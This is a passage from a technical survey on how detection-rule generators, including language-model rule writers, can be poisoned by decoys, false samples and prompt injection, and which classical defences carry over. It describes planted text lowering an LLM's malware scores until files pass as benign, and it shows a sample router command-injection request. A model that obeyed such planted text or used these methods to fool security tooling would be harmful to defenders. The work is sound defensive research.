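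A system that trusted only well-known projects would have ignored most of the usable exploit code. Of the 128 exploits that VulnCheck approved, 72 had no GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and another 21 had only one.

Even working exploit code can mislead a rule writer. Baines describes a public scanning script that separates the parts of a web request with the same fixed string as real attacks recorded by VulnCheck. The sender of a request can choose almost any separator, but a model that compared the script with the attacks might treat this string as a required feature of the attack. The resulting rule would catch only attacks that used the same separator.

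## Which classical defences still apply

Running public exploit code against a vulnerable test server shows whether the code works. A defender who then changes one part of the attack and runs it again can also learn whether the attack needs that part. The classical defences that best resisted decoys similarly found required features by observing the software under attack, whereas Polygraph and Hamsa compared samples. This approach works the same way whether a person or a language model writes the rule, but the defender must be able to run the attack and recognise when it succeeds.

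### Tracing an exploit back to its input

TaintCheck can keep false samples out of the malicious collection, and it can also show which bytes of a request caused an exploit. Newsome and Song (2005), in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits*, describe its method, taint tracking. TaintCheck runs the server in an emulator and follows the attacker's data through it:

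1. It marks all data that arrives from the network as tainted.
2. When an instruction copies tainted data or calculates with it, TaintCheck marks the result as tainted too.
3. Before the server jumps to another piece of code, TaintCheck looks at the destination address. The server's own code normally supplies this address, so a tainted one is strong evidence of a hijack.
4. After detecting a hijack, TaintCheck follows its records back to the bytes of the request that supplied the address.

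Newsome and Song tried this on the exploit for ATPhttpd, the web server also used to test red herring attacks. Such an attack usually works only if the three leading bytes of the address stay the same. In a week of web traffic from a research laboratory, those three bytes occurred in one of 59,250 connections, a false-alarm rate of 0.0017%. A single sample was therefore enough for a usable rule. Decoys in the exploit's padding could not have changed the rule, because the server doesn't use the padding as an address.

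An exploit may need features other than the address. To find them, Newsome and Song propose recording how the server uses every byte. If a byte never affects a branch or a calculation, never reaches the operating system and never runs as code, it is probably filler. Bytes that the server uses only after the hijack may also be unnecessary. An attacker could make the server perform pointless operations on the filler, so the analysis would have to work out which operations matter. Newsome and Song left that to future work.

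The TaintCheck prototype slowed servers by a factor of 1.5 to 40, but a defender doesn't have to check every request. If a share *d* of the vulnerable servers each check a share *s* of their requests, TaintCheck should detect a new worm after it has compromised about 1/(*ds*) servers. With both shares at 10%, that is about 100 servers.

The method detects only some attacks. By default, TaintCheck checks for tainted jump addresses and tainted format strings, the templates that control how a program prints text. It would not detect a request that gets past a login page without hijacking the server.

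### Rules that describe the flaw

In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues expected analysis of a running server to resist decoys because it ignores features that don't affect whether the exploit succeeds. They also noted that this analysis can produce conditions other than the presence of a string, such as a minimum field length.

In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (2006), Brumley, Newsome and colleagues build rules from the flaw in the software instead of from the text of one attack. Ideally, such a rule matches every input that exploits the flaw and no others.

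The ATPhttpd exploit carried its red herring decoys in the padding. A rule that flagged any request long enough to cause the overflow would measure the padding without comparing its contents, so no decoy could get into the rule.

Real rules only approximate this ideal. A program that analyses one run of the server finds only one route to the flaw, and an attacker may know another. *ShieldGen* (Cui, Peinado and colleagues, 2007) addresses this by using a description of the data format to generate variants of one working exploit. A detector checks whether each variant still exploits the flaw, and the system uses the results to decide which variants to try next and what the rule should require.

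In tests on three known vulnerabilities, ShieldGen's rules caused no false alarms and few misses. Cui and colleagues attribute the misses to imperfect format descriptions and the limited number of variants. They also studied 25 vulnerabilities that Microsoft announced between 2003 and 2006 and estimated that ShieldGen could produce good rules for a large portion of them.

Speed need not be an obstacle. *Fast and black-box exploit detection and signature generation for commodity software* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that avoids tracking every instruction, runs the server at almost its normal speed and produces a rule within seconds.

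All these methods assume that the attack exploits a flaw in software that the defender can run. Using a language model doesn't change that assumption, and a system could give the model the methods' results. But the assumption doesn't hold for most malware files, which need no flaw if a user starts them. Two programs that steal passwords may also have no code in common.

Some malware depends on things its author can't change. A malicious document may exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, and vulnerability-based signatures apply there as they do to worms. A program that steals saved passwords has to get at them where the browser stores them, and the browser's developers chose that location. A Sigma rule could flag unfamiliar programs that open the password file. This is a weaker guarantee, since the malware might get the passwords another way, such as by making the browser read the file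 for it.

### A model's judgement in place of execution

Defenders often have a recording of an attack but not the device it targeted. In *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules*, Yamamoto and Katsurai (2026) have a language model judge which part of the attack matters. Their system writes Suricata rules from single web requests that attack routers and other internet-connected devices.

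The model first picks the parameter, a named value in the request, that the attack probably exploits. It writes a short Python test that separates the attack's value from benign values of the same parameter. It also writes a mock server that imitates the device. A program then checks four things:

- The mock server gives a valid response to the attack.
- Changing the parameter changes what the server does.
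- Benign values don't satisfy the Python test.
- The server's log shows that it processed the parameter.

If a check fails, the model receives a diagnosis and revises its draft, for up to 13 rounds. Once a draft passes, an ordinary program builds the Suricata rule from the request's method, path, parameter and attack value. The Python test doesn't become part of the rule. If no draft passes, the system produces no rule.

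Yamamoto and Katsurai tested the system on attacks against 281 known vulnerabilities, running each three times with the small model Qwen3-8B. The rules detected 81.5% of the attacks and flagged none of 281 benign communications. With the same model, GRIDAI detected 69.5% and flagged 0.5%.

Yamamoto and Katsurai measured the 81.5% on the same requests from which the system had written the rules, so it is not a detection rate for new attacks. They call it the success rate of rule generation. The system produced no rule for the other 18.5% of attacks. The false-alarm figure is also less certain than it looks, because even if the true rate were 1%, a sample of 281 would contain no false alarms about 6% of the time.

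Without the rounds of checking and revision, detection fell to 41.3%, but the false-alarm rate stayed at zero. The checks therefore mainly helped the system produce rules. The rules raised no false alarms because they were narrow. Each one applies to a single path and parameter and tests for something from the observed attack value.

The mock server can't replace the real device, because the same model chooses the parameter and writes the server that confirms the choice. An attacker could add a suspicious-looking parameter that the real device ignores. If the model chose that parameter, it would probably write a mock server that processes it, and all four checks could pass. The attack value can also contain details the attacker can change freely, such as the address of a download server.

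Yamamoto and Katsurai leave tests on real or emulated devices, and on several variants of each attack, to future work. For now, their results support using a model to suggest which features matter, but not to confirm that they do.

### Removing one feature at a time

To expose decoys, a test has to change the sample the rule came from. Running a new rule on the unchanged sample, as ADÉ and Trident do, can't expose a decoy, because the sample contains it. For each condition in the rule, the defender removes or varies the matching feature, then runs the altered attack against the vulnerable software. If the attack still works but the rule misses it, the rule depends on something the attack doesn't need.

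In 2005, Newsome and Song suggested a simple version of this test: flip bits in an attack and see whether it still succeeds. ShieldGen's variants serve a similar purpose. No published system that uses a language model to write rules appears to include the full test.

Take an invented router with a diagnostic page that pings an address. The page passes the address to the router's command line without checking it, and an attacker sends this request:

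```
POST /diag/ping.cgi
User-Agent: NetProbe/4.1

addr=127.0.0.1;reboot&sync=qz7731
```

The semicolon ends the ping command, and the router then runs the attacker's command, `reboot`. A model drafts a rule that requires the path, `addr=`, a semicolon in the value of `addr`, `NetProbe/4.1` and `sync=qz7731`. The defender tries each change on a router of the same model:

| Change to the request | Router runs the command | Rule matches | Conclusion |
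|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | The test setup works |
| Different path | No | No | The attack needs the path |
| `addr` renamed | No | No | The attack needs this parameter |
| Semicolon deleted | No | No | The attack needs a separator |
| Semicolon replaced by a vertical bar | Yes | No | Other separators work too |
| `reboot` replaced by another command | Yes | Yes | The rule was right to ignore the command |
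| `NetProbe/4.1` changed | Yes | No | Decoy |
| `sync=qz7731` deleted | Yes | No | Decoy |

The corrected rule requires the path and an `addr` value that contains any command separator. Only deleting features would have left the semicolon in the rule, and the attacker could have evaded the rule by switching to a vertical bar.

An attacker could try to defeat the test by including a required feature twice. Suppose the page has a second vulnerable parameter, `gateway`, and the request puts the command in both parameters. Deleting either one leaves a working attack, so both look like decoys. A rule that omits both might require only the path, which would flag everyone who uses the diagnostic page.

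A defender can find out which features an attack needs by removing them one at a time. If the attack still works without a feature, the defender leaves that feature out while testing the next one. Otherwise, the defender puts it back. For 20 features this takes 20 runs, whereas testing every combination would take more than a million. If adding features never stops the attack from working, the attack needs every feature that remains at the end.

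This version contains only one of the two parameters, say `gateway`. The defender then has to remove `gateway` from the original request and start again, which reveals that `addr` works too. The rule should match either parameter.

Unreliable exploits need to be run several times. If the original attack works 80% of the time, one failure after a change could easily be due to chance, but five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 0.03% of the time. The result may also apply to only one version of the software, since a hijacking address that works on one version may fail on another.

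The test is much less conclusive for malware files. The router's software determines what an exploit needs, and the attacker can't rewrite that software. The attacker does write the malware, though, and could make it stop running if a decoy is missing. The test would then correctly find that this sample needs the decoy, but the attacker could remove both the check and the decoy from the next version.

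Malware that stays inactive on test machines causes a similar problem, because every change seems to break it. For files, the test can eliminate decoys that the malware ignores, but it can't show that a rule will last.

### Sources that the attacker doesn't control

Another classical suggestion was to learn from malicious samples that do not come from attackers. A security company could write its own exploit for the router flaw, which would contain neither `NetProbe/4.1` nor `sync=qz7731`. Comparing it with the attacker's exploit would expose both strings as decoys. CTI-REALM similarly staged its own attacks to produce logs. This defence works as well for a language model as for Polygraph, but someone has to understand the attack well enough to reproduce it.

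Many sources can share one origin, as the ransomware variants made from one file and the copied antivirus labels show. A rule writer could count samples and reports by origin, as Santos-Grueiro's program did with strings, if it recorded where each came from. Scoring sources by credibility is a weaker substitute, because an attacker can build a reputation.

### Separating data from instructions

Classical signature generators needed no protection from prompt injection. For a language model, the usual defence is to mark the sample as untrusted data and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it.

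This defence cut the models' errors by only roughly half in Santos-Grueiro's study and the ALIBI experiment. Filters also did much worse in 2026 when Crawford and McClure adapted their planted text to the filters. A good result against fixed text is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can test text against it.

In *MARS* (Choi, 2026), the model does not give the final verdict. It lists claims about what a file can do, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula scores each claim by multiplying its category's weight by a multiplier for its severity, then adds up the scores. Sensitive system functions, for example, have a weight of 2.2, and signs of legitimacy have a weight of −1.5.

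A fixed formula doesn't prevent manipulation, because the model still supplies the claims. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a file needs a total of 6.1 to raise an alert. Suppose the model reports sensitive functions (2.2 × 1.25), a way of surviving a restart (2.0 × 1.25) and obfuscation (1.2 × 1.0). The total is 6.45, enough for an alert. If planted text leads the model to add one medium-severity sign of legitimacy, the total falls to 4.95 and the file counts as benign.

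Choi tested MARS on planted text, using three models and 182 files, half of them malicious. The models had instructions to treat text from the files as untrusted. Inserting text that resembled instructions had no clear effect on average. The share of malicious files that raised an alert rose by 3.0 percentage points when the models gave the verdict directly and fell by 1.5 points when the formula did, but both confidence intervals included zero.

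The average barely moved, but results differed widely between models. With the formula, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the alert on 28 of the 44 malicious files that had raised one before, compared with 5 of 75 for Gemma4-31B and none of 64 for GLM-5.2. Other malicious files must have gained alerts to keep the average steady. Some of these changes were probably ordinary variation, since in ten runs on unchanged Windows files, Gemini's alerts under the formula were inconsistent for a third of the files.

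Text that made the files look benign reduced alerts by 4.4 points for direct verdicts but had no clear effect under the formula. However, on the main set of 1,195 files, the formula was less accurate than direct verdicts for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 points.

These results don't establish that MARS resists prompt injection. Choi used fixed text not adapted to the models, and added it to the stored evidence without altering the programs. Also, MARS classifies files rather than writing detection rules.

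Restricting what the model can do seems more reliable than asking it to ignore instructions. In Santos-Grueiro's study, a separate program blocked the unsafe actions that the models proposed despite the marking. A rule writer could apply the same principle by letting the model choose features while an ordinary program writes the rule, as Yamamoto and Katsurai do. If that program has no way to write exceptions, planted text can't make it add one for the attacker's domain. The text could still lead the model to choose the wrong features, so the rule would also need the removal test.

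### Approval, trial periods and withdrawal

A person can approve each rule before the software uses it, as ADÉ's reviewers do. This defence works only if there are few enough rules to read and the reviewer can recognise a bad one.

At five minutes each, Trident's 13,998 rules would take one person nearly 1,170 hours to review, or about 29 working weeks. Decoys are also hard to recognise, because a reviewer who sees `sync=qz7731` in a rule can't tell from the rule whether the router uses that parameter. Security professionals did no better than guessing at recognising invented threat reports, though nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers notice a decoy in a rule.

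Reviewers would be more useful if they saw the results of the removal test and the source of each condition. They could also concentrate on exceptions and rules that block activity, because those changes do the most harm when wrong.

During a trial period, the rule only raises alerts. This tests it on the organisation's real activity, including software missing from the benign collection, and doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of the text. Newsome and Song describe checking the matches with TaintCheck, which can run each request that a new rule flags and determine whether it contains an exploit. They recommend this especially for rules from other organisations, which may be careless or hostile.

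A trial can still miss rare activity. If staff use the hospital's laboratory program once a month, a seven-day trial has about a 23% chance of including it. An attacker who uses dates can choose one after the trial ends. Trials also don't reveal attacks that the rule misses, because once the attacker abandons a decoy, the rule stops producing alerts, just as it would if the attack had ended.

The software doesn't block the attack during the trial, which could be worse than some false alarms if the attack is a fast worm. In a slower campaign, an alert may give staff enough time to act.

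Some bad rules will get through, so defenders need a quick way to withdraw them. Withdrawal works the same way whether a person, a signature generator or a language model wrote the rule. It is easier if the system records which samples and reports led to each rule, because defenders can then find every rule and exception that came from a report that turns out to be false. Exceptions could also expire automatically unless someone renews them.

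An attacker could abuse rule withdrawal by sending harmless requests that match a good rule until the defender removes it. Returning the rule to alert-only mode is safer than deleting it, because the rule stops blocking requests but still detects them. The defender should also keep the old samples and run every replacement rule on them, so that past corrections aren't lost.

### The defences compared

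"Fully" here means that a defence works as well for a language model that writes detection rules as it did for signature generators, not that it stops every attack.

| Defence | Attack addressed | Carries over? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking and vulnerability-based signatures, for exploits | Decoys, false samples | Fully | The attacked software determines the required features, and the attacker can't change it |
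| The same methods, for malware files | Decoys, false samples | Partly | Most files exploit no flaw, and their authors can rewrite what the program needs |
| Feature-removal test | Decoys | Fully for exploits, partly for files | It needs a working attack and a reliable sign of success |
| Running the rule on its source sample | Decoys | Not at all | The sample contains the decoys |
| Thresholds set on benign data | Decoys | Partly | They suit rules that count strings, but only if the model picks enough required features |
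| Learners with mistake bounds | Decoys | Not at all by default | A model that drafts each rule afresh doesn't keep its corrections |
| Tests on benign data | Allergy attacks | Partly | They miss rare programs and future activity |
| Independent sources | Decoys, false samples, false reports | Partly | Many sources copy one another, and a new attack may have only one |
| Separation of data and instructions | Prompt injection | Partly; no classical version | Models still follow some planted text, but limits on their actions help |
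| Human approval | All | Partly | Models can write more rules than people can read, and decoys can look plausible |
| Alert-only trial | Allergy attacks | Fully | It tests the rule on real activity, whoever wrote it, but doesn't reveal misses |
| Withdrawal | Allergy attacks, false reports | Fully | It limits the damage however the bad rule arose, once someone notices |
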